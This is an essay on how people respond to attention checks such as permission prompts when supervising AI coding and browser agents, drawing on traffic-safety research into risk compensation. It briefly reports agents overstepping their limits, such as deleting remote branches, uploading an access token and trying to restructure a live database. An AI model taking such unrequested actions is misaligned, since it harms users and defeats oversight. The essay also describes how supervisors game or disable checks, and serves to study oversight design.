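# Risk compensation and gaming when people supervise AI agents through attention checks

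## What attention checks on AI agents are, and how people can respond to them

A developer has asked a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software, to repair a project that no longer installs. The agent stops and asks permission to run the command `python3 setup.py`. The developer can approve it, approve it along with all later commands of the same kind, or refuse. It is the fiftieth such request that day. The command is probably harmless, as the others were, but the prompt shows only the script's name, and approving it runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of what agents do to their users' files, uses the same command to show how little information a prompt can give the person answering it. Fifty requests in a day is not unusual. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the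 coding agent Claude Code, puts the number of security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day.

A request like this is an attention check. It briefly asks a person to show, by a click, touch, glance or reply, that they are supervising an automated system. Cars that steer themselves part of the time also use attention checks, and a good deal of research covers how drivers respond to them and to safety measures generally. Some of that research should apply to AI agents. How much applies depends on what the check does and on which of several different ways people respond to it.

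### What the supervisor is there to do

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define an AI agent as a system that combines a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) with other software, so that it can call and run external tools. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), which announced an agent that used a web browser, describes it more plainly: "you give it a task and it will execute it." Agents are supervised because a mistake made with these tools can delete a file or send an email to the wrong person, whereas a chatbot's mistake only produces a bad paragraph.

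*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the supervisor of a coding agent has two things to look at, the code the agent produces and the actions it takes along the way. In an earlier version of Claude Code's security page, Anthropic held users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approving them.

Judging an agent's actions is harder than it sounds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some incidents from the company's internal log. One agent deleted remote branches (shared lines of work on a project) after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. These agents had taken more initiative than their users intended, without anyone attacking them. Anthropic remarks that such actions tend to look like reasonable problem-solving,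 so a supervisor who looks only for signs of malice will miss them. Supervisors also have to judge whether they wanted the action, which means remembering what they asked for and working out what the command would do.

### Three kinds of check

The check in the opening case is a permission prompt, in which the agent asks the user to approve or refuse one action before taking it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode lets the agent read files and run a fixed set of read-only commands without asking, but the agent must ask before it edits files or runs other commands. Agents that work in a browser ask at different moments. For example, Operator selected every GitHub notification in a user's inbox, then asked whether to delete them.

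Claude Code's prompts come mostly from rules in the software around the model, whereas Operator's came from the model itself, which OpenAI had trained to ask before taking actions with outside effects. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the product, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have on a set of 607 test tasks, so in the remaining cases even a perfectly attentive user would have had no prompt to answer.

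Permission prompts are becoming less common. Since August 2026, Claude Code has started most new sessions with an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks actions in place of a human approver. But Manual mode is still available, and when Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, four relied on user approval at least some of the time.

OpenAI's "watch mode" checked only that the user was present and active. It switched on at certain websites where a mistake by Operator could do more harm. The system card's example is email, where Operator might inadvertently share sensitive information, and the launch announcement adds financial services. Operator paused automatically on these sites when the user became inactive or navigated away from the page. The user then saw a warning with the site's name, a notice that it handled sensitive data, and two buttons,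 "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". The work could resume once the user came back. Watch mode did not require the user to approve any particular step.

When Operator became ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI kept watch mode and made it slightly stricter. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it switched on in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. OpenAI said it might revisit this arrangement, and it has since withdrawn the agent. The replacement does nearly the opposite. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users that a task can continue after they close the computer, and that it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Watch mode is therefore mostly a past design, but it still matters because it is the check on AI agents most like the one in cars.

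The third check is the attention reminder, which is used in cars with partial driving automation. These systems steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a US research body, the driver must still handle many routine tasks, monitor the automation and be ready to take over. The car checks for a sign of attention, usually hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, and warns the driver when that sign is missing.

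Reminders in partly automated cars escalate if the driver does not respond. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that a Nissan system that requires hands on the wheel gave a sound and a visual alert about six seconds after the driver disengaged, and pulsed the brakes at about 21 seconds. Another system began an emergency slowdown at 16 seconds. Seven systems gave no alert that used two senses at once within the first 15 seconds. Some cars also impose a lockout, which makes the automation unavailable for a time after the driver ignores the reminders.

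Unlike watch mode and the car's reminder, a permission prompt requires a judgement, and sometimes the right answer is no. Touching the wheel is always the correct response to the car's reminder, but a developer who clicks "approve" may be right or wrong, and the click doesn't show which.

### Protection and checking

An attention check can prevent harm only by changing what the person does. When a reminder sounds in a car, the driver may look up and brake, but if the driver touches the wheel without looking up, the reminder has not made the drive any safer. A fastened seat belt, by contrast, reduces injury in a crash whether the driver is alert, bored or asleep.

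AI agents have both sorts of safeguard, often in the same product. The nearest thing to a seat belt is a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces on what a program can read, change or contact. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes permission modes, which control whether Claude asks before an action, from sandboxes, which control what the action can reach once it runs. The two can look alike to the user. In Manual mode, for instance, Claude Code asks before its file tools touch anything outside the project folder, but a command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's own account can. With a properly configured sandbox, an inattentive approval can do damage only inside the boundary. Sandboxing also reduces how often the user is asked. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer prompts.

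The distinction isn't absolute. An unanswered permission prompt blocks the action, and watch mode stopped Operator when the user left, so both protect a user who is absent. The car's emergency slowdown similarly protects an unresponsive driver. None of these measures can handle a person who supplies the signal without paying attention.

This matters when applying findings from cars to agents. Suppose researchers established that drivers go a little faster once they wear seat belts. That would be evidence about protection, most naturally comparable to a developer giving an agent more freedom inside a sandbox. Applying it to permission prompts requires the further assumption that a prompt makes people *feel* protected as a belt does, which may be true. But a belt still softens the crash even if it makes its wearer bolder, whereas a prompt that makes its user bolder and then goes unread does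 nothing to reduce the harm. Checks can also fail completely without anyone becoming bolder, which has no real parallel in a fastened seat belt. Studies of attention reminders are a closer match for permission prompts, and closer still for watch mode.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) classifies partial driving automation as a convenience feature and sees no evidence that it makes driving safer. A driver who looks away more with the automation on may be responding to the automation, to the attention reminders that come with it, or to both.

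### Four responses that look alike

For the developer in the opening case, with the same agent and the same stream of prompts, checking can go wrong in at least four ways, which people often confuse with one another.

Knowing that the agent has to ask first, the developer might take more risk by connecting it to the live customer database instead of a copy. Taking more risk because one feels better protected is called risk compensation. When the protection comes from safety regulation, it is usually called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued that drivers respond to mandatory safety equipment in this way. A developer who compensates may still read every prompt carefully, so a record of their clicks would not reveal the added danger, which comes from the access they gave the agent.

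Or they might stop reading the prompts. They study the first ten, skim the next twenty, and by the fiftieth press the key as soon as the box appears. This is habituation, a weakening response to a signal that recurs many times without consequence. With permission prompts, it is called approval fatigue. The developer doesn't decide to accept more danger and may not notice the change. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which is consistent with habituation but could also reflect a long run of harmless commands. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. They also described skipping review under time pressure, which seems to deserve a separate label because someone in a hurry may know what they are skipping.

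Gaming the check takes some effort, because it means producing the signal the check measures without the attention that signal is supposed to indicate. The developer writes a short program that answers "yes" to every prompt, starts it, and goes to lunch. The program is a defeat device, an object or program that games a check on a person's behalf. A gadget that nudged the mouse every few seconds might have defeated watch mode, if mouse movement counted as activity.

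Finally, the developer can switch the check off. Claude Code has a bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking permission, and by Anthropic's count a quarter of interactive sessions start in it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes some users who turned on a similar "YOLO mode" and accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. A developer can also switch off only part of the check. Telling the agent to stop asking about `python3`, for example, in effect approves any Python script the agent writes. Unlike gaming, switching the check off deceives nobody, because the vendor supplies the setting and an employer can see who uses it. It also doesn't have to end supervision. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, experienced Claude Code users enabled automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted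 the agent more often, so some of them seem to have replaced one way of supervising with another.

The habituated developer, the lunch-break program and a careful developer with a well-behaved agent could all produce the same log of fifty approvals, but the remedies have little in common. Fewer prompts might get the habituated developer reading again, but would do nothing about the live database.

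### Putting a number on what is lost

Researchers who study risk compensation want to know how much of a safety measure's benefit it eats up. Let *D* be the harm that the measure would prevent if people behaved exactly as before, and let *c* be the offset, the share of that benefit lost to riskier behaviour. Then

net benefit = *D*(1 − *c*)

Suppose permission prompts at a company would prevent 100 harmful actions a year if developers kept giving their agents the same work and the same access.

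| Offset *c* | Net benefit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 × 1 = 100 | Nobody takes more risk, and the full benefit arrives |
| 0.4 | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | Riskier behaviour cancels 40 of the 100 |
| 1 | 100 × 0 = 0 | The company is exactly as safe as it was without prompts |
| 1.2 | 100 × (−0.2) = −20 | The measure backfires, with 20 more harmful actions than before |

An offset of 0.4 significantly reduces the prompts' safety benefit, but that isn't a reason to remove them, at least if they have no other drawbacks. The prompts stop improving safety only when the offset is 1 or more.

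*D* needs more care for a check than for a seat belt, because it already assumes an attentive person. For example, when OpenAI ran Operator's model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, it found 13 errors, five of them irreversible to some degree or possibly severe. OpenAI credits confirmations with reducing the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, but the test it describes measured how often the model asked for confirmation, not how well users answered. The 90% is best read as an estimate of *D*, the reduction confirmations would achieve if users read them.

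Inattention also reduces the benefit, in a way that *c* does not measure. If developers at the imaginary company take no new risks but read only one prompt in five and approve the rest unread, the prompts prevent roughly 20 harmful actions instead of 100. If they read every prompt but give agents so much more access that *c* is 0.8, the prompts also prevent 20 on balance. The company's incident count would be the same in both cases, so someone looking only at that count could easily attribute the first loss to risk compensation when there had been none.

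## The view that safety measures lead people to take more risk

In 1938, Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make anyone safer. Better brakes shorten a car's stopping distance, but drivers soon learn the new distance and leave the same relative margin as before. Vrolix (2006) quotes their argument at the start of *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a review of later research.

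Economists later made the idea more precise. They argued that drivers want safety but also want to arrive early and enjoy the drive, and that they constantly trade these off against one another. Speeding is less dangerous in a safer car, so a driver who speeds up in one is making a reasonable choice. Estimates of a safety measure's benefit that assume behaviour will stay the same will therefore be too high.

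### Peltzman's model

In Sam Peltzman's 1975 model, drivers want both safety and what Peltzman called driving intensity, which includes speed, following other cars closely, taking chances at junctions, and thrills. More intensity means a higher probability of death, and each driver chooses the mix they like best.

Suppose a regulator requires a safer car. At any given intensity the driver is less likely to die, so each increase in speed adds less danger than it used to. Peltzman treats intensity as a normal good, meaning that people want more of it when they are better off. The driver therefore speeds up, which reduces the safety gain that engineers predicted. Depending on their tastes, the driver might keep most of the gain, keep none of it, or end up in more danger than before the car improved.

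Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, write out a version of the model for a driver who decides whether to buy an airbag and how fast to drive:

expected utility = *Y* + *V*(*s*) − *P* × *L* − *k*

*Y* is the driver's income, *V*(*s*) is the value in money of driving at speed *s*, *P* is the probability of an accident that causes an injury, *L* is the cost of that injury, and *k* is the price of the airbag. *P* rises with speed. The airbag lowers the expected cost of injury, *P* × *L*, at any given speed, so even a careful driver who judges the risk correctly gains by going faster, until a little more speed is no longer worth the added danger.

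David Henderson, an economist who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, describes the offset on Econlib as an application of the law of demand, which says that when the price of something falls, people buy more of it. An example with invented figures shows how much behavior has to change to wipe out a safety gain. If each unit of driving intensity carries a yearly risk of death of 10 in a million, a driver who uses 10 units faces a total risk of 100 in a million. A safer car cuts the risk per unit to 6, so the total falls to 60 if the driver changes nothing. If they go up to 12 units, the total is 72, and they have lost 12 of the 40 gained, or 30%. To return to 100, they would have to use almost 17 units, two-thirds more than before. The measure backfires only if demand for intensity is what economists call elastic, meaning here that drivers increase their intensity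 enough to more than cancel the lower risk per unit, and the law of demand doesn't imply that they will.

The view implies that people should slow down when they lose protection, as Henderson did on a family drive. Henderson's daughter, then about seven, asked to unfasten her seat belt to reach a book in the back of the car. Her parents agreed, but Henderson slowed from 65 or 70 miles an hour to 55 and watched the road more closely until she had finished. Henderson also argues that more intense driving is itself a benefit because it saves time. By that reasoning, a safety measure can leave drivers better off even if its safety gain vanishes entirely, although it has failed to do what the regulator wanted.

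### What Peltzman found

The rules that Peltzman studied came into force in the United States from the mid-1960s. They required seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, windscreens that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices.

Peltzman used US accident data from 1947 to 1972. He estimated how the death rate had moved before regulation with alcohol, the number of young drivers, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a general trend, then projected that relationship forward to show roughly what would have happened without the rules. If the rules had worked, actual deaths should have been well below the projection, but they weren't. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reprints the conclusion Peltzman held most confidently,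 that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate."

Although total deaths stayed flat, the data suggested that some car occupants had survived who would otherwise have died, while more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. This pattern is better evidence for the theory than the flat total, which could also have occurred if the safety devices didn't work. An ineffective padded dashboard would not increase pedestrian deaths, but faster driving would, because the new equipment protected only the people inside the car.

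Peltzman attributed only part of the shortfall to riskier driving. Some motorists would have bought safety equipment without any law, so the rules added less protection than the engineers had estimated. Peltzman also never observed anyone's driving, only its results in national statistics. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), a monograph from the same year, concludes more modestly that the evidence broadly fits some increase in risk-taking. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) disputed the analysis. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. But Peltzman stands by the theory, and says that critics dispute the size of the offset in particular cases, not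 whether people respond at all.

Motor racing offers clearer evidence, because all drivers get the same equipment and officials count every crash. Henderson cites Pope and Tollison's 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. After NASCAR made a head-and-neck restraint compulsory, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased. Drivers apparently raced harder because they were better protected, which offset some of the safety gain but left much of it.

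### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis theory. He argued that people constantly compare the risk they perceive with a target level they are willing to accept, and adjust their behavior until the two match. If a road feels safer than the target, drivers speed up or pay less attention, and if it feels more dangerous, they take more care. In his view, a new safety device can lower the accident rate for a while, but once drivers have adjusted, the rate returns to whatever the population is willing to tolerate.

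Wilde therefore predicts an offset of 1 in the long run for any measure that doesn't change the target level of risk. In the invented example above, this means the driver always returns to a risk of 100 in a million, however good the car. Peltzman's model is equally consistent with a final risk of 72 in a million. Since Wilde's theory implies that equipment can't help for long, he advises governments to change how much risk people want, by rewarding drivers who avoid crashes and punishing those who don't.

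The usual illustration is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, then returned to their earlier level over the following year. Wilde argues that the change frightened drivers into taking great care until they got used to it. He is probably right, but this is weak evidence that people fully offset safety gains. The switch made driving feel more dangerous without making cars or roads safer, so drivers had no safety gain to offset. Peltzman's model can also account for people taking more care while they think the danger is high.

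Critics also object, Vrolix reports, that Wilde doesn't explain in detail how people set their target or how a researcher could measure it. If deaths fall and stay down, a defender of the theory can say that the target must have fallen too. The case for taking risk compensation seriously doesn't depend on Wilde being right, and it is stronger without the claim that only motivation works.

### Taxis with better brakes

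The most persuasive experiment took place in Munich in the 1980s. Aschenbrenner and Biehl studied a taxi company that had fitted part of its fleet with anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so a driver can still steer while braking hard. The taxis were otherwise identical, and the researchers assigned drivers to them at random. Random assignment matters because private motorists who choose to pay extra for better brakes may already drive differently.

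According to Vrolix, the taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed slightly more than the others, although the difference was small enough to be chance. They should have crashed less if everyone had driven as before. Their drivers also braked violently more often, turned more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately, looked less far ahead and drove faster. They got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of company records, the two groups had similar numbers of accidents of similar severity, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more of them on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

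The observations of driving show that the drivers behaved as the theory predicted. This makes it less likely that anti-lock brakes were never much use, which the accident figures alone could mean. The researchers identified inattention among drivers who felt safer as one mechanism, and this is the form of compensation most relevant to supervising an agent. However, ordinary motorists may give up less of the safety benefit than taxi drivers, who earn more by finishing trips sooner and have a lot of practice at judging what a car can do.

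Other studies found more limited examples of the same behaviour. In a 1997 study, Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis travelling between Oslo and its airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 kilometres an hour. In a Canadian study of 81 drivers by Grant and Smiley, those who had been shown how much control the brakes gave them took curves faster than the others. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts around a track, and those who started without a seat belt sped up after putting one on.

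### Following individual drivers

Outside an experiment, it is hard to separate how a safer car changes people's driving from how the people who choose safer cars already drove. If careful people buy most of the cars with airbags, those cars will have fewer injured drivers even if the airbags do nothing, and a researcher could easily miss that their owners have become a little less careful. Peltzman's national statistics couldn't settle this because they didn't show who owned which car.

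Winston and colleagues tried to separate the effect of safety devices from the kind of driver who chooses them by following the same people over several years. They surveyed drivers in Washington State about their cars and matched the answers to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. The sample had 1,307 drivers and 6,234 yearly observations. Over that period, 271 of the drivers moved to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. The researchers estimated the choice of car and the chance of an accident together, relying on insurance discounts and previous ownership of a car with the same device, which should affect what people buy but not whether they crash. Previous ownership is questionable for this purpose, since someone who has already bought a car with an airbag may simply be cautious.

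Married drivers were more likely than others to have both devices, and those with some college education were more likely to have airbags. The researchers found no sign that people with poor driving records were buying the devices. They concluded that safety-conscious drivers bought them. They also concluded that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and that drivers were trading the added safety for faster trips.

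The data support the finding about who buys the equipment better than they support the one about speed. The study didn't measure how fast anyone drove, and its original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so the estimates are very imprecise. The best estimate is that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, which is consistent with anything from a reduction of roughly 70% to an increase of roughly 30%. The study puts the government's engineering forecast of the reduction in injuries at 20% in one place and at up to 40% in another. The best estimate implies that drivers offset half the benefit if the correct forecast is 40%, but none of it if the forecast is 20%. Winston and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out either partial or complete offset.

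Two of the three, Maheshri and Winston (2026), argue in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that most research on car safety is poorly suited to detecting compensation. Volunteers on a test track or in a simulator face no real danger or other real consequences, so they have little reason to make the trade-offs they would make on the road. Police reports cover only trips that ended in a crash, not the far more numerous trips in which a driver avoided one. The same objections would apply to a study in which volunteers supervise an AI agent on a disposable computer, or to one that looks only at incidents where an agent did damage. The Munich trial avoids both problems because its drivers were working in real traffic and the researchers recorded how they drove whether or not they crashed.

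*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) finds that driver-assistance systems reduce a motorist's risk of any accident by 11 to 14% and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. So even economists who take offsetting behaviour seriously have found a technology that reduces accidents despite it. This result is a problem for Wilde's theory, at least over the period studied, but it is consistent with Peltzman's, which never specified how large the offset would be.

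### What the view predicts for attention checks

A developer who supervises an agent also trades safety against other things, mainly time. Watching is tedious, and an agent with more access gets more done. On this view, a developer who trusts permission prompts to alert them at dangerous moments will look away for longer, delegate riskier tasks and grant wider access. Similarly, a driver who expects a reminder after six seconds may keep reading a text message until it sounds.

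The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. While an agent works, a developer can spend between 4 and 20 minutes on something else. The first minutes away are the most valuable because the developer does the most urgent work first. Each minute away adds $4 of expected harm without a check, or $2 with permission prompts that stop half the harm.

| Minutes away | Value of the time | Harm without check | Net without check | Harm with check | Net with check |
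|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $36 | $16 | $20 | $8 | $28 |
| 8 | $64 | $32 | $32 | $16 | $48 |
| 12 | $84 | $48 | **$36** | $24 | $60 |
| 16 | $96 | $64 | $32 | $32 | **$64** |
| 20 | $100 | $80 | $20 | $40 | $60 |

Without the check, the developer does best by leaving for 12 minutes, at an expected harm of $48. With the check, a 12-minute absence would reduce the expected harm to $24, but the developer now does best by leaving for 16 minutes, which brings it to $32. The longer absence offsets $8 of the $24 reduction, or one third. The developer is still both safer and better off than without the check.

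The result is different for a more dangerous task. Suppose each minute away adds $8 of expected harm without the check and $4 with it. Without the check, the developer leaves for only 4 minutes, for an expected harm of $32. With it, the developer leaves for 12 minutes, and the expected harm rises by 50% to $48. If this example is realistic, the check is most likely to backfire on tasks that people would hardly have delegated without it, such as changes to a live database.

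The developer's choice depends on what they *believe* the check does. If the prompts in the first task stop nothing, perhaps because the developer no longer reads them, but the developer still thinks they stop half the harm, the developer will leave for 16 minutes. Each minute actually costs $4, so the expected harm is $64 instead of $48.

Vrolix describes four conditions, from the traffic researcher James Hedlund, under which people are likely to compensate for a safety measure. They must notice the measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change their behavior, and be free to change it. Permission prompts seem to meet all four. Users can't miss the prompts, plausibly feel in control because of them, have plenty of other work to do, and in most cases decide what the agent may access. An employer who sets the agent's access centrally removes much of that freedom, so the theory predicts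 less compensation there.

Vrolix also reports, from several studies, that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent accidents, like better brakes, than for measures that make accidents less harmful, like airbags. Drivers can feel their brakes working every day, but most never see their airbag inflate. Permission prompts are more like brakes in this respect, and a sandbox, which limits the damage an agent can do, is more like an airbag. If the pattern carries over, users will offset more of the safety gained from prompts than from a sandbox by taking more risk.

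The harm may also fall on different people, as it did with Peltzman's pedestrians. A developer reading a prompt will probably notice a command that threatens their own files. They may be worse at spotting one that exposes a customer's records, and they lose less if they miss it. If the prompts make them comfortable giving the agent access to both, their own losses could fall while their customers' losses rise.

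A company could test whether users compensate in these ways by randomly assigning developers to do their real work with or without prompts. It could then compare which tasks the two groups delegate, what access they grant and how long they leave the agent alone. It could also tell some developers truthfully how often the prompts fail to prevent harm. If the developers are compensating, those who learn that the prompts fail more often than they thought should come back to the screen sooner.

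## The view that people give back only part of the safety gain

Most traffic-safety researchers agree that drivers respond to safety measures, but they disagree with Peltzman, and much more with Wilde, about how large the response is. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Leonard Evans (1991) quotes an early statement of their position by R. J. Smeed. Smeed wrote in 1949 that motorists will nearly always be tempted to go faster on better roads, but he saw no reason why the extra speed should exactly cancel the benefit. He thought some measures would do better than others and that governments should choose those.

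On this view, the offset is usually between 0 and 1 and depends on the safety measure. A company that puts permission prompts on its agents should expect riskier delegation to cancel some of the safety gain, and it would want to know which safeguards lose the least.

### Reworking Peltzman's figures

Peltzman's conclusion that the rules of the 1960s did not reduce deaths depends on his projection of how many people would have died without the rules. If that projection was too low, the rules could have saved thousands of lives and still appeared to have no effect.

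Robertson examined Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and called the conclusions "unwarranted". In Peltzman's model, drivers take more risks in a safer car, partly to save time and earn more. Robertson argued that the evidence did not support the idea that people drive this way, and cited data Peltzman had not considered, indicating that the standards reduced deaths. Several other researchers had already found that seat belts, and the designs manufacturers adopted to meet the federal standards, substantially reduced deaths among car occupants.

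National death rates are hard to interpret because many things affect them at once. If lorries made up a growing share of traffic in the late 1960s and killed more people per mile than cars did, an analyst who left them out would blame the extra deaths on other changes in those years, including the new rules.

Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, added four variables to Peltzman's: lorries, the average weight of cars, and the shares of driving on rural roads and on limited-access highways. According to Vrolix, they also extended the data to 1981 and analysed deaths inside cars separately from deaths of pedestrians and cyclists. They found some sign that regulation had increased deaths outside the car, as Peltzman's theory predicts, but the increase was far too small to cancel out the lives saved inside. They concluded that the engineering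 effects "appear to swamp the behavioural responses".

This is a problem for Peltzman's estimate, but not for the theory. It is also a reason for some caution about both studies, because they used the same kind of data, and adding a few variables and nine more years changed the estimate from no benefit to a large one.

### A scale that runs in both directions

Evans objects to the term "risk compensation" itself, because it suggests that people always give some safety back and that researchers know why they do it. He prefers "human behavior feedback", which he measures with a parameter *f*:

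actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × expected change in safety

This is the formula for net benefit with the sign of the offset *c* reversed, so an offset of 0.4 is an *f* of −0.4. A positive *f* means people became more careful and the measure did better than the engineers predicted.

| *f* | Offset *c* | Result | Example from Evans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Below 0 | Better than expected | The US speed limit of 55 miles an hour (tentative) |
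| 0 | 0 | As expected | Protective beams inside car doors |
| Between −1 and 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Part of the gain lost | Studded winter tyres |
| −1 | 1 | No effect | Driver education |
| Below −1 | Above 1 | Backfires | Painted pedestrian crossings |

The studded tyres are a typical case of partial offset. Swedish drivers who had them took a bend faster than other drivers but kept more grip in reserve. An experiment by Evans and Herman gives a rough idea of how large the offset can be. They had people pull out in front of an oncoming car, sometimes with their car's full acceleration and sometimes with less. Full acceleration made the manoeuvre safer by 0.50 seconds, but drivers gave up 0.37 seconds of this by accepting smaller gaps. That is a large offset, 0.74, but it leaves about a quarter of the gain.

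The speed limit that the United States introduced in 1974 may have improved safety more than expected. Various crash and death rates also fell on roads where the limit had not changed, perhaps because drivers kept their slower habits there. Evans treats this as uncertain because the limit, a fuel-saving measure, arrived amid many other disruptions to traffic. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe a similar spillover among delivery drivers working towards a safety target. Drivers met the target whether or not they had chosen it themselves, but those who had chosen it also began using their turn signals and seat belts more. If the same is true of developers who supervise AI agents, they may become more careful in other ways only if they, rather than their employer, decide which actions need a prompt.

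Painted crossings turned out to be much less safe than expected. Herms counted 177 pedestrians hit over five years in 400 painted crossings and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but after allowing for that, a pedestrian was still about twice as likely to be hit there. Evans's explanation is that the paint made pedestrians feel secure while approaching drivers took no more care than before.

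The crossings fit a model by the researcher Klebelsberg, described by Vrolix, in which a measure improves safety if it increases people's actual safety more than their sense of safety. A sandbox that the user has never heard of easily meets this condition, while a prompt that the user no longer reads but still finds reassuring does not.

Evans also doubts the economists' assumption that most drivers trade safety for time. People leaving work wait for a lift that is slower than the stairs and then amble to their cars, so it seems implausible that they start weighing a few seconds against the risk of death when they drive. He mentions an August survey in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants were driving around just to keep cool. This is a good reason to expect small offsets in everyday driving. It is less reassuring about AI agents, because people delegate work to them largely to save time.

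### Seat-belt laws and the people outside the car

Seat-belt laws gave researchers another chance to look for the pattern in Peltzman's data, with fewer deaths inside cars and more outside them.

Several early studies of seat-belt laws found that car occupants became safer while more pedestrians and cyclists died. Vrolix reports that Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain's 1983 law, casualties fell by 23% among car drivers, but deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. In the United States, William Evans and John Graham found a benefit of about 8% for car occupants. In states with weaker enforcement, they also found 8.7% more deaths among pedestrians and 14.3% more among cyclists.

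These percentages make the offset look larger than it is, because far fewer people die outside cars than inside them. In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States had roughly 35,000 occupant deaths and 5,000 other traffic deaths a year. An 8% fall in occupant deaths saves 2,800 lives a year, while a 10% rise in other deaths adds 500. So even taken at face value, results like these suggest that drivers gave back only part of the gain.

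In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) collected figures on how many people actually wore belts in each US state from 1983 to 1997. In a simple comparison, more belt use went with more deaths among both car occupants and people outside cars, such as pedestrians. The deaths outside cars seemed to support Peltzman, but the occupant deaths would suggest that belts were killing the people who wore them. A more plausible explanation is that people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous.

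Cohen and Einav dealt with this in two steps. They first compared each state with itself over time, and higher belt use was then linked to fewer occupant deaths, as expected. But danger can also change within a state from year to year, so they next looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker laws raised it by about 11. With this correction, the estimated benefit to occupants roughly doubled, and the effect on people outside the car was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

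The effect may still not have been zero. In one version of the analysis, the coefficients imply about 13 extra deaths outside the car for every 100 lives saved inside it, with a margin of error from about 13 fewer deaths to 40 more. In another version, the best estimate is a slight fall in those deaths. These figures are compatible with some compensation but hard to reconcile with a complete offset.

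One result fits this view less well. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the federal government's figure was 5,536. Drivers might have lost the difference by taking risks that mainly endangered themselves, which would not show up in pedestrian deaths. But Cohen and Einav also found no significant effect on the number of accidents, in a smaller set of data from 17 states, so the government's figure may have been too high.

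Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 and found that the stricter laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. The reduction grew from about 5% in a law's first year to between 8 and 9% after four years or more, which is hard to reconcile with Wilde's claim that drivers eventually return to their old level of risk. Most of their estimates show no effect on people outside the car. But when they gave more weight to states with more people, three of four estimates showed more such deaths after a state moved from a weaker law to a stricter one, so an effect can't be ruled out.

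Leonard Evans reviewed the earlier evidence on belts and concluded that *f* was between −0.1 and 0.2, and probably positive. He suggested that fastening a belt may remind drivers that they could crash. An attention check is also a reminder, so it might make people more careful in the same way, at least while they still notice it.

### Evidence from helmets, vaccines and driver assistance

In *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when wearing a helmet. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. Ten of the studies linked helmets with safer cycling. These counts probably make helmets look somewhat better than they are, because cautious people may be more likely to wear one. Self-selection also biased the early research on seat belts, but in the opposite direction.

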